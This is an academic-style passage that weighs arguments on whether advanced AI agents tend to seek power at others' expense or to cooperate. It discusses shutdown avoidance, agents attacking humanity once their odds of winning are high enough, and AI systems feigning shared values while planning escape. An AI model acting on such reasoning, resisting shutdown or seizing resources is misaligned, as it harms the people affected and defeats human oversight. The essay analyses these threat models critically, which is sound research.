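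An agent that cares somewhat about the village may still destroy it. If the agent could gain 8 by using the village's materials elsewhere, it will take them if it values the undisturbed village at 5, but not if it values it at 10. Agents in the model make the same kind of comparison when choosing between trade and force, as the purchasing agent did with its two suppliers.

The model's most important assumption for judging conduct is that only the final state matters. An agent can't object to theft itself, only to some trace of it that remains in the final state and that its utility function assigns a value. Most people who refuse to rob a bank do so without comparing final states of the universe, so the model leaves out one of the most common reasons for not taking things. It also has only one decision-maker, so the villagers can bargain, form an alliance or retaliate only if the rules for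 their region include those responses.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They claim to support his argument only as far as such simple models apply to reality. The theorems are still useful to a designer because they show that an agent like this will not spare a region whose resources it could use unless its utility function gives that region enough weight.

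### Counting the goals that favour more options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent could have, instead of following one agent with a known goal. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the greatest total reward. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is the discount rate.

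They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it in a state *s* as follows:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward in the agent's current state, and V\*(*s*) is the total reward an optimal policy would collect from that state onward. Subtracting R(*s*) removes a reward the agent can no longer affect. The fraction converts the remaining total into a reward per step, and the average is over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability.

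Adding a fourth outcome to the earlier example with two doors shows how the measure works. The left door now leads to a corridor with one room, A, and the right door leads to a corridor with three, B, C and D. The agent stays forever in whichever room it enters, and the corridors carry no reward. We draw a reward for each room independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best room is behind the right-hand door three times in four. The left-hand corridor has a POWER of 0.5, the average of a single draw. In the right-hand corridor, the agent gets the best of three draws. The chance that all three are below some number *x* is *x*³, so the chance that the best exceeds *x* is 1 − *x*³. Adding this up over all values of *x* from 0 to 1 gives a POWER of 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The door that is more likely to be the best choice therefore also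 leads to more power.

The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn uniformly. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The highest reward is in A in 6 of these and behind the right-hand door in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if one action leaves the agent with a copy of all the options that another would leave, and possibly more, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour the first action.

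Shutdown is often like room A, a single state that the agent can never leave, while an agent that stays on can usually reach many others. The theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. In one of the paper's examples, a Pac-Man player who runs into a ghost ends up in one "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of lasting patterns of play. Most ways of rewarding those patterns favour staying alive, though few resemble the real game's score.

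In the example with the rooms, though, the agent that goes right takes nothing from anyone, because no one else is in the building. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power in their sense disempowers others. Without that link, the theorem is about keeping options open, not about being self-seeking.

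The theorem also covers only optimal policies, which complex AI systems rarely have. Defenders have tried to close this gap. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that training leaves an agent with some goal that fits the rewards it received, and shows that, under simplifying assumptions, such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This improves the argument by considering only goals that training could have produced, rather than all possible goals, but the argument still requires a view about which of those goals are likely.

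### From useful to pursued

Thorstad argues that none of this supports the usual conclusion that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Bostrom reasons that because power would help with many goals, many agents will pursue it. Thorstad challenges this inference with his example of the bank he wouldn't rob. The example counts at least as strongly against the self-seeking claim, which adds that agents will pursue their goals at others' expense.

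He first objects that Turner and colleagues bring in shutdown avoidance at the wrong point in the argument. Resistance to shutdown explains why an agent that is already trying to disempower humanity is hard to stop, but not why it started trying, because an agent that wants to save the whales also has a reason to stay switched on.

Thorstad's second objection is that counting rearranged rewards doesn't show which rewards an agent is likely to have. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible. The count gives the two people equal weight, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out like the other one. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most rearrangements would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely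 to become a criminal.

This objection is sound but limited, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The defender's best answer is that designers often fail to do so. Thorstad himself describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and, when moved to a place with plenty of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. If training can go wrong this way, we can't assume that advanced agents will have the goals their makers intended.

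He replies that such examples involve very simple systems, and that a language model is unlikely to make the same mistake. When he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. That is some evidence that it understood what people would object to. But it is little evidence of what an agent would do if it could carry out such a plan, and a system can understand an objection without giving it any weight. Even with the keys example and the cancer question, we are still unsure how often training will produce harmful goals in advanced agents.

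The third objection is more technical and more damaging to the counting argument. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, staying awake offers only three, and each state's value is drawn independently, the best state will be in Dreamland nine times in twelve. By the same reasoning used to show that agents avoid shutdown, most would now choose to go to sleep. If that reasoning were sound, adding Dreamland would be an easy way to make AI safe, which is implausible.

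The natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, and would value all nine states about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but points out that it abandons counting states. The same problem arises with the four rooms. If B, C and D are all alike to the agent, they share one reward, and the best room is behind the right-hand door only half the time. Staying on surely does offer differences that would matter under many goals. But saying so assumes something about agents' goals, and counting all possible goals was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

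### When seeking power is the default

Tarsney tries to save what is right in the idea without relying on rewards that arrive step by step. His agent wants certain final outcomes, and its situation determines which probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. The agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about every distribution it could in the other, plus some it couldn't. An agent with randomly drawn goals is then more likely than not to choose the situation that gives it more power. If the larger set of distributions extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the situation with the larger set.

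Survival fits this definition well, because an agent that stays alive could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. Free information fits too, since the agent can always ignore it. These results go beyond the definition, because they imply that an agent may give something up or run a risk to gain power, and that in the second case almost any agent will do so if the risk is small enough.

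Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and then the answer can depend on what kind of goals the agent has. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two kinds of control:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving a 50% chance of each of the others.
- It can raise the chance of one outcome to 60%, leaving a 20% chance of each of the others.

An agent that is easy to please might value two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while raising the chance of a good one gives it only 0.8. An agent that is hard to please might value just one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0. It would rather raise the chance of the good outcome, which gives it 0.6, than rule out a bad one, which gives it 0.5. Tarsney uses an example of this type to prove that no ranking of *all* situations by power can predict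 what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

He thinks the idea is more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected utility maximisers would find that tempting, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to get it. In a world of many strong agents, where no agent can hope for so much power and seeking it means giving up a quiet life, he expects the idea to be of relatively little use for prediction.

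Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He is right, but if half of all equally capable agents would not tend to seek power, the tendency can't follow from their capability.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't count power-seeking among them. Gallow warns that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, and we learn nothing by discovering that agents would benefit from it. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds a tendency to favour keeping options open. But disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad concludes more broadly that we can't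 show agents to be power-seeking in a troubling sense without substantial assumptions about what they want.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree more about how to define power than about what agents will do. Neither shows that an agent can gain power only at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. When people want different things and won't defer to each other, they compete for power, at least in part. Tarsney leaves for future work the question of when agents in general would have reason to disempower others, which Turner and colleagues also left open.

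### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks bases his argument on natural selection rather than on what an agent would choose if it reasoned well. He points out that natural selection needs only individuals that vary, traits that carry over from one generation to the next, and some variants that spread more than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions because developers release many versions, build new ones from old ones, and keep those that perform best. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour agents that deceive others and gain power, because organisations that hold back will lose to those that don't.

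A small difference in how often agents are copied can have a large effect. Suppose one agent in a hundred cuts corners at other people's expense, and that in each generation such agents leave 1.2 times as many copies as the others. After 25 generations, they make up about half of the population, and after 50 they make up about 99%. This can happen without anyone intending it and without any agent working out that power is useful, so Thorstad's objections to counting goals don't affect this argument.

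The result depends on the figure of 1.2. If customers drop agents that cut corners, so that those agents leave only 0.8 times as many copies as the others, their share of the population will fall from 99% to less than 1% after 50 generations. The agents are equally capable in both cases, but the cases differ in who decides which agents to copy and what those people can see.

Hendrycks would reply that the people deciding are under pressure themselves. A company that insists on scrupulous agents may lose business to a rival that doesn't, and harm to outsiders may never reduce its sales. He also argues that the mechanisms that favoured cooperation among animals and people may not protect us. AI systems that return favours, for example, have little reason to treat people well if people have little to offer them. These are serious reasons to expect trouble in a badly regulated market. But they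 depend on circumstances that Hendrycks himself proposes to change through the motives designers give to agents, constraints on what agents can do, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

An agent can also spread without being self-seeking, because selection favours whatever gets it copied, and that might be generosity. If people choose an assistant because it warns them when they are about to overpay, even though it would earn more by keeping quiet, then it spreads by giving up earnings to help others.

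### The conditions for taking from others

Leaving selection aside, the arguments from usefulness support a narrower claim than the one at issue. An advanced agent will tend to advance its goals at others' expense if it meets the following conditions:

- It cares about results far enough ahead for gathering resources to pay off, unlike an agent that is concerned only with its next answer.
- Further resources or options would still improve its prospects.
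- It has an opportunity to take them that beats trading or going without, once it has counted the price of conflict.
- It doesn't give enough weight to the people it would harm, or to rules against harming them, to outweigh the gain.

This explains how an agent with a harmless purpose can become dangerous, and why good behaviour while an agent is weak may not last once it has better opportunities. It could even describe the default for agents that companies build, if enough of them meet the conditions. Finding out whether they do would require studying how developers train agents and where they use them.

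But the self-seeking claim is about every advanced agent, whatever its training, instructions or circumstances, and each condition on the list concerns one of those things. The orthogonality thesis, which many people who warn about power-seeking accept, is a further problem for the view that the tendency is inherent. It holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, which would mean that an extremely capable agent could care a great deal about the people it might harm.

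The two purchasing agents differ only in how much weight they give to keeping their commitments. Both plan years ahead, could use the 8,000 dollars, and can cheat the closing firm with little risk. The first meets all four conditions and breaks the contract. The second meets only the first three, because keeping its commitments matters more to it than the money. Omohundro's reasoning implies that the second agent also has a reason to protect its goals from modification, including its commitment to keeping its word.

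## Checking the case that agents are cooperative

If the cooperative claim is true, every advanced agent resembles the second purchasing agent, which gives up 8,000 dollars to keep its word to a firm that can't hurt it. An equally capable agent that tends to break such contracts could not exist. People who expect advanced agents to cooperate have argued for this from the meaning of "intelligence", from moral truths that a clever agent would discover, from self-interest, and from the similarity of AI systems to one another.

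### Putting cooperation into the definition

Waser thinks the danger comes from picturing intelligence as only problem-solving, so he wanted to include the desire to live and work with others in its definition. Every intelligent agent would then have that desire by definition, but we would learn nothing about agents that are merely good at solving problems. A pessimist could just as easily define intelligence as the ability and desire to dominate, and so "prove" that every intelligent agent is self-seeking.

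To explain why ability and the desire to live with others go together in people, Waser cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who describes humans as descended from a long line of animals that had to live in groups to survive. An AI system has no such ancestry, and Waser doesn't rely on ability alone to make one sociable. In his 2014 paper, he writes that moral sense, not rationality, holds humans in check, and he wants designers to give artificial minds moral emotions that those minds can't edit.

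His example of what can go wrong is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented its own problem-solving rules and scored them by their usefulness. One rule quickly earned almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that it did this by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. He eventually moved part of the code to where the rest of the program couldn't change it. If great ability always brought a desire to work well with others, designers wouldn't need to install moral emotions or prevent agents from changing them.

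### Discovering what is right

Someone who thinks that morality resembles mathematics has a more substantial argument. A proof is valid whoever checks it, so a person, a machine and an extraterrestrial who reason correctly will agree on the theorem. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, applies the same thought to ethics. If there are objective moral truths, AI systems might discover them and come to share our values without anyone forcing them to. She calls this natural alignment. Getting from there to the cooperative claim takes four premises:

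1. Some moral truths hold for every agent, whatever it happens to want.
2. Every advanced agent will discover them.
3. Knowing them will motivate the agent strongly enough to override its other goals.
4. They require the agent to give way to others, including people, when interests conflict.

If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. Sekatskaya claims only a decent chance of agreement, because even if moral truths exist, we don't know what they are or how an AI system would find them.

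She also points out that recognising an obligation is different from having no choice. People break moral laws all the time, unlike laws of physics, and on her view they deserve praise for keeping them only because they could have done otherwise. This makes the third premise hard to defend. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) traces the disagreement back to Kant, who held that more rational beings have both better moral insight and better motivation to act on it, and to Hume, who denied this. Everyday experience seems to favour Hume at least some of the time, since people often know what they ought to do and don't do it.

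The fourth premise can fail even if the first three are true. Müller and Cannon say that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might come to accept them. In Sekatskaya's milder case, an AI system that found its developers' values conflicted with the true ones would have a duty to disobey them. An agent could therefore be morally perfect and still refuse to give way to the people it deals with.

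The philosopher Steve Petersen makes a different argument in "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017). He argues that the goals we would like a superintelligence to have are too complex to write down in advance, so it would have to learn them, which involves reasoning about goals. A superintelligence would see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. Petersen concludes that its reasoning about its own goals could therefore be ethical reasoning, which takes everyone's goals into account.

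Petersen's argument is more promising for an agent that is still working out what to want than for one with a simple, settled goal such as low cost. But even the first kind of agent could understand other people's goals without giving them any weight. A purchasing agent could understand a supplier's hopes as well as the supplier does, and use that knowledge to drive a harder bargain.

### The orthogonality thesis as a reply

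In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong answers the argument from moral insight by defending the orthogonality thesis. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants to be much less efficient, for example, won't stay intelligent for long. He defends a restricted version, which is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

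Armstrong first considers what is possible in principle. AIXI is an idealised agent that would maximise whatever reward signal someone gave it, although no real computer could run it. Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design the best program that could exist in our world for pursuing some goal G. Anyone who thinks that no capable agent can have goal G must hold that this designer would fail, and that a human society with a strong enough motive, huge resources and a million years to work on the problem would also fail.

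For agents about as intelligent as people, Armstrong relies on the variety of human goals. If engineers could make a digital copy of a human mind, they could copy a saint or a serial killer. They could also build in goals that no person has ever had. A person threatened with a gun will work hard at a task that means nothing to them, without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong suggests that one program could contain both the gunman and the hostage.

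For the hardest case, agents far more intelligent than people, he imagines an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose an ordinary purchasing program asked an oracle what would happen if it broke each of its contracts, and then broke the ones that would save the most money. The program and the oracle together would make a superintelligent agent whose only goal was low cost. A believer in moral insight could reply that the oracle would guess the purpose of the questions and refuse to answer, as a decent accountant might. That reply implies that nobody, however skilled, could ever build a system that predicts extremely well and is indifferent to how people use its predictions.

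Armstrong thinks it even less likely that all superintelligent systems would end up with the same few goals, because their designers would try to build their own goals into them. For convergence to happen, designers would have to fail even if they saw it coming and did everything they could to prevent it.

He admits that these arguments don't prove the thesis for agents we could actually build. But a critic of the cooperative claim needs only one possible agent that is capable and tends to take advantage of others, and the digital copy of a brilliant swindler would qualify. The copy wouldn't have to be superintelligent, since "advanced" means only at least as capable as skilled humans. Someone who rejects this example would have to deny that such a copy is possible, or that it would still swindle.

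### Can a general intelligence ignore ethics?

Müller and Cannon object that the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. People who warn about superintelligence combine the thesis with the premise that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control. According to Müller and Cannon, this premise is about general intelligence, which is more like our own and includes the ability to question whether a task is worth doing. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may choose to lose a battle to win the war.

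Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who fear such a system suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances of winning. But they also suppose that it couldn't think that winning by superior play is more honourable, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its thinking arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can think about banks couldn't also think about whether Go matters.

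The objection is relevant to the cooperative claim because skilled humans can think about their goals, so we can reasonably expect advanced agents to do the same. Suppose AlphaGo+++ can think about honour as easily as about banks. It might conclude that bribery is dishonourable by the standards of Go players, but keep bribing people because it doesn't want to meet those standards. Being able to question a goal doesn't guarantee that an agent will give it up.

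Müller and Cannon answer that people do sometimes revise their goals after thinking about them, and act accordingly. This is a good reason to doubt that a general intelligence would never do the same. But the cooperative claim requires reflection to make every advanced agent considerate, and people who reflect on their goals sometimes become more ruthless. Müller and Cannon don't claim otherwise, and they note that the orthogonality thesis is much stronger than the denial that more intelligent beings are automatically more ethical. So one can reject the thesis, as they do for general intelligence, without believing that intelligence makes agents moral.

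### Inheriting a conscience

An agent might have a conscience without discovering any moral truths. Sekatskaya's second route to natural alignment is convergent evolution, the process that gave sharks and dolphins similar streamlined bodies because both live in water. She suggests that any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, since groups without one tend to die out. AI systems that had to cooperate to survive might arrive at similar rules. They would also have a head start, because they absorb human moral habits from their training text and developers reinforce those habits in training.

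However, a system that controlled its own servers could delete its conscience. Sekatskaya considers whether it would. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us from caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse the pill, even if they were offered a reward and knew they wouldn't be punished, because they judge the result by their current values. For the same reason, an AI system that identified with its moral values might choose not to delete its conscience.

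This is a good answer to anyone who assumes a powerful AI system would discard its conscience as soon as it could. But the reasoning is much the same as Omohundro's about why agents protect their goals, and it works just as well for bad values. The first purchasing agent would also refuse a pill that made it care about suppliers, because caring would raise its costs. The thought experiment helps explain how a conscience could last, but not why every capable agent would have one to begin with.

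Sekatskaya's argument also has conditions: the agent must wholeheartedly identify with its moral values, its developers must let it develop its own character, and the law must recognise its rights. If developers keep controlling AI systems by threatening to modify or delete them, she expects the systems to pretend to share our values while planning to escape. An agent's cooperation isn't inherent if it depends on how people treat the agent.

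*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies more heavily on the text that language models learn from. It argues that this text instills human values so deeply that training can't remove them without also making the models less capable. As evidence, it cites "uncensored" models, whose safety training hobbyists have undone, and says they are reliably less capable. If so, the retraining itself may be the cause, rather than the loss of values. Retraining the same models just as heavily for a harmless purpose would show whether they lose as much ability. The essay also acknowledges that human writing records cruelty as well as kindness.

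The essay also argues that cooperation is the normal condition of complex systems. It draws on the biologist Michael Levin, who describes a cancer cell as one that has lost its connection to the rest of the body and gone back to looking after itself. On this view, an agent that turns everything into paperclips would be a similar pathology. But the healthy cells of a body share nearly all their genes and usually live or die together, so they have few conflicts of interest. Their cooperation also doesn't extend beyond the body, as when a wolf's cells work together while the wolf eats a sheep.

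The essay claims less than its title suggests. It concedes that a superintelligence with arbitrary goals is logically possible, and its prediction covers only systems descended from language models. If the prediction is right, cooperation may be the default for an important group of AI systems, but that would not make it inherent to advanced agents.

### Cooperating because it pays

Waser's best-known argument is that a far-sighted agent will treat others well because they would otherwise turn on it. This argument doesn't assume that moral truths exist or that the agent has a conscience. In *Ethics as an Attractor*, Goertzel explains that if ethical behaviour is an attractor, a society that almost has ethics will go on to develop it, but there may be other attractors with very different properties, and a society that starts near one of those may end up there instead.

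Game theorists study this kind of cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. They receive the following points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 for each | 0 for the agent, 5 for the partner |
| Agent defects | 5 for the agent, 0 for the partner | 1 for each |

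In a single game, an agent that maximizes only its own points does better by defecting. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if its partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner defects. This is a social dilemma because two such agents get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game can change the result. If the partner cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects forever, an agent that defects now gets 5 points instead of 3 in this round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. If the agent gives each round *w* times the weight of the one before, the later losses add up to 2*w* + 2*w*² + 2*w*³ + ... = 2*w*/(1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.5, this equals the immediate gain of 2 points. An agent with a *w* of 0.5 or more therefore has no reason to defect, and at 0.9 it would lose 18 points to gain 2.

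This supports Waser's view that foresight can make cooperation worthwhile, but it doesn't make cooperation inevitable. If both agents always defect, one that switches to cooperation alone gets 0 instead of 1. Mutual defection is therefore stable too, like a second hollow for the marble. Cooperation can also break down if both agents know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so neither can expect a reward for cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The purchasing agent's last deal with the closing firm is such a final round.

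Retaliation must also hurt the agent enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If the partner is so weak that its retaliation leaves the agent with 2.5 points a round instead of 1, the agent loses only half a point per later round compared with the 3 it gets from cooperating. It then has to weight the future at 0.8 or more for cooperation to be worthwhile. If the partner can't push the agent below 3 points, the agent is better off defecting however much it values the future. Waser reports that Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman made this objection to his argument in 2010, asking what would happen if an AI system were too powerful for humans to threaten.

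Waser answers that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability will eventually win even if nobody can threaten the AI system. But a powerful system that values diversity could build diverse AI systems and consult them instead of us. Even if it wanted human advice, it could take that advice without giving anything in return.

Waser had given an economic version of this answer in the comments on Goertzel's post. Goertzel had suggested that a much more capable group might exploit a weaker one indefinitely. Waser replied that slavery ended because it was less economically viable than cooperation, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel pointed out that slaves had never been drastically less capable than their owners. Even if Waser is right about the economics, slavery lasted for centuries, and people living alongside a powerful AI system will also care about how it treats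 them in the meantime.

An agent that cooperates only because defecting would leave it worse off isn't cooperative in the sense used here. Armstrong says an AI system skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served the system's purpose.

### When conflict is a bad bet

A self-interested agent can still have reason to cooperate if it isn't sure of winning a conflict. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, compares what an AI system can expect from cooperating and from attacking, given that it might lose. He argues that a system that might plausibly overpower humanity, but can't be confident of doing so, is less threatening than Omohundro's analysis suggests. It is less likely to win a conflict than a very powerful system, so it also has less reason to start one.

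Suppose people offer an AI system 40 of 100 units of resources if it stays peaceful. If it attacks and wins, it gets all 100, and if it loses, it gets nothing. A risk-neutral agent, which values every unit equally, will attack if its chance of winning is above 40%. Most people would be more cautious because the first 40 units would matter more to them than the next 60. An agent that values resources by their square root values 40 units at about 6.3 and 100 units at 10, so it will attack only if its chance of winning is above about 63%.

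| How the agent values resources | Chance of winning above which it attacks |
|---|---|
| Every unit equally | 40% |
| By their square root | 63% |
| By the logarithm of one plus the number of units | 80% |
| No use for more than 40 units | Never |

Shulman's suggestions would raise these thresholds. If we can't make AI systems reliably safe, he says, we could at least build ones whose demands take little to satisfy, like those of the agent in the last row. We could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system gets from cooperating and what it would get from winning. An offer of 60 units instead of 40 would raise the risk-neutral agent's threshold to 60%. But the agent would have to believe that people would keep the promise, and they might be tempted to break it once the agent could no longer fight.

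A large advantage in power removes most of this protection. Every agent in the table except the last would attack if it had a 95% chance of winning. To keep the square-root agent peaceful, people would have to guarantee it just over 90 of the 100 units. Shulman's comparison therefore gives a reason to expect cooperation from agents that might lose a fight or want little, and to fear agents that would probably win and want a lot.

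Daniel Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, is more hopeful because he thinks extra resources soon bring very little benefit. He imagines two pairs of foragers whose luck varies from day to day. In one pair, whoever has a big haul shares it with the one who found nothing, and both survive. The other two don't share, and both eventually starve. Someone with more than they can use loses little by sharing, so Vallstrom expects people, old civilisations and AI systems to become more cooperative as they gain resources. This might even explain why we see no sign of civilisations that have taken over whole galaxies.

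The evidence is mixed. Vallstrom cites studies in which well-being rises with the logarithm of income, and in which wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But he also cites experiments in which one person splits a sum of money with another who can't refuse, and the share given away falls as the sum grows. We can infer little from seeing no signs of other civilisations, because we would also see none if no others existed.

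The bigger problem is that human well-being may be a poor guide to what an artificial agent wants. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values the billionth as much as the first, so it belongs in the first row of the table. Vallstrom could answer that evolution will weed out such agents, since he expects it to favour cooperation among AI systems that reproduce with variation. But Hendrycks expects the same mechanism to favour deception and power-seeking. Either could be right about a given population, though not both, depending on what gets AI systems copied there.

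### Copies and readable code

AI systems may have ways of cooperating that people lack, because developers can copy them exactly. Suppose two copies of one agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, working for different clients, and each wants only points for its own client. (If both wanted to maximise the total, they would have no conflict.) If the copies are in identical situations and neither chooses at random, they will make the same choice, so they will get 3 points each if they cooperate or 1 point each if they defect.

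Whether they get the better result depends on how they reason. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause will defect, because its choice doesn't affect its copy's choice and defecting scores more whatever the copy does. Both copies then get 1 point each. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

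The copies don't have to be exact for this to work. Let *p* be the chance that the partner makes the same choice as the agent. If the agent cooperates, it can expect 3*p* points, because it gets 3 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. If it defects, it can expect *p* + 5(1 − *p*) points, or 5 − 4*p*, because it gets 1 if the choices match and 5 if they don't. Cooperating is better when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, which means *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. With an 80% chance of matching choices, cooperation is worth 2.4 points and defection 1.8. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is correct, so we can't assume that every capable agent would use the one that favours cooperation.

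Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate without treating their choices as evidence. Suppose each agent submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. One agent submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If the second agent submits the same program, both agents get 3 points. If it submits any other program, the first program defects, and the second agent can get at most 1 point. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own program, and game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

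Two programs that each cooperate only if the other's code is identical can cooperate even in a single game, with no future rounds in which to retaliate. This arrangement is fragile, since an extra space in one of them would make both defect. A program that cooperates whenever it can prove that its partner will cooperate is less fragile. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so being able to read each other's code doesn't guarantee cooperation. Each agent also has to be sure that the code it reads is the code its partner will run.

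The argument from similarity therefore suggests that AI systems may cooperate with one another where strangers would not if they are copies that treat their own choices as evidence of what the other copies will do, or if they can check each other's programs. Their cooperation may harm other people, as the ring of buying agents does by holding prices down.

By the same logic, these agents have little reason to cooperate with people, who can't submit their source code or prove what they will do. An AI system might also doubt that a person's choice would match its own. If it put the chance of a match at 55%, it would expect 1.65 points from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting.

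## Checking whether an agent can have neither tendency

An AI system that has no reason to cooperate with people doesn't necessarily have a reason to exploit them. It might want nothing that they have, or it might settle conflicts in a way that favours neither side. Several writers have described agents that seem to have neither tendency, and some have started to build them, but most of these agents lack only one of the traits that worry people.

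### What a real example needs

A convincing counterexample to both claims must be an advanced agent. A thermostat exploits nobody and makes no sacrifices, but it isn't advanced. An impersonal final goal is neither self-seeking nor cooperative, but the two claims are about conduct, so the agent must also act in a way that is neither.

The agent that always picks the first option on a randomly ordered list took points from its partner in 50 of its 100 chances. Another agent could reach the same total by taking from all 50 strangers it met and giving way to all 50 allies, but that agent would have both tendencies, each under its own condition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives an everyday example of a conditional preference. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but once asked to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. The dog isn't indifferent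 just because its preference depends on whether it has been asked.

To tell the two kinds of agent apart, researchers would have to sort the record by partner, stakes, risk of getting caught and, for language models, prompt wording. The agent with allies is still an exception to both universal claims, but it does have tendencies.

Leaving people alone is also different from cooperating with them. The agent described earlier, which wants a warehouse full of paperclips, could gain 7 units of energy by covering a village's fields with solar panels. If its designers make it assign such low value to any action outside the warehouse that it never takes one, it gives up the 7 units. We can test whether it does this for the villagers' sake by replacing the village with an empty desert. If the agent still stays inside, the villagers weren't the reason. It also won't lend its pumps when the village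 floods, even if it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

This warehouse agent passes up chances to take and chances to give, so it fits neither description, and its rule doesn't limit how clever it can be. The example is imperfect because the agent's goal can still conflict with other people's interests inside the warehouse. If a villager leaves a steel bicycle there, the agent will probably turn it into paperclips. The agent lacks a general tendency to exploit others only if such conflicts are a small share of its opportunities.

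### A goal that concerns nobody

Bostrom imagines an AI system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. This goal is impersonal, so the system is neither selfish nor benevolent in its final goals.

The agent could still act as a selfish one would. Hotels and their guests get in the way of counting, more computers would help it keep track of the grains, and every recount would make a mistake less likely. The goal gives no weight to the guests, so if the agent could clear the beach at little risk, it would have a reason to do so and no reason not to. An impersonal goal therefore makes only an agent's motives, not its conduct, neither selfish nor benevolent.

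### Agents with little use for more

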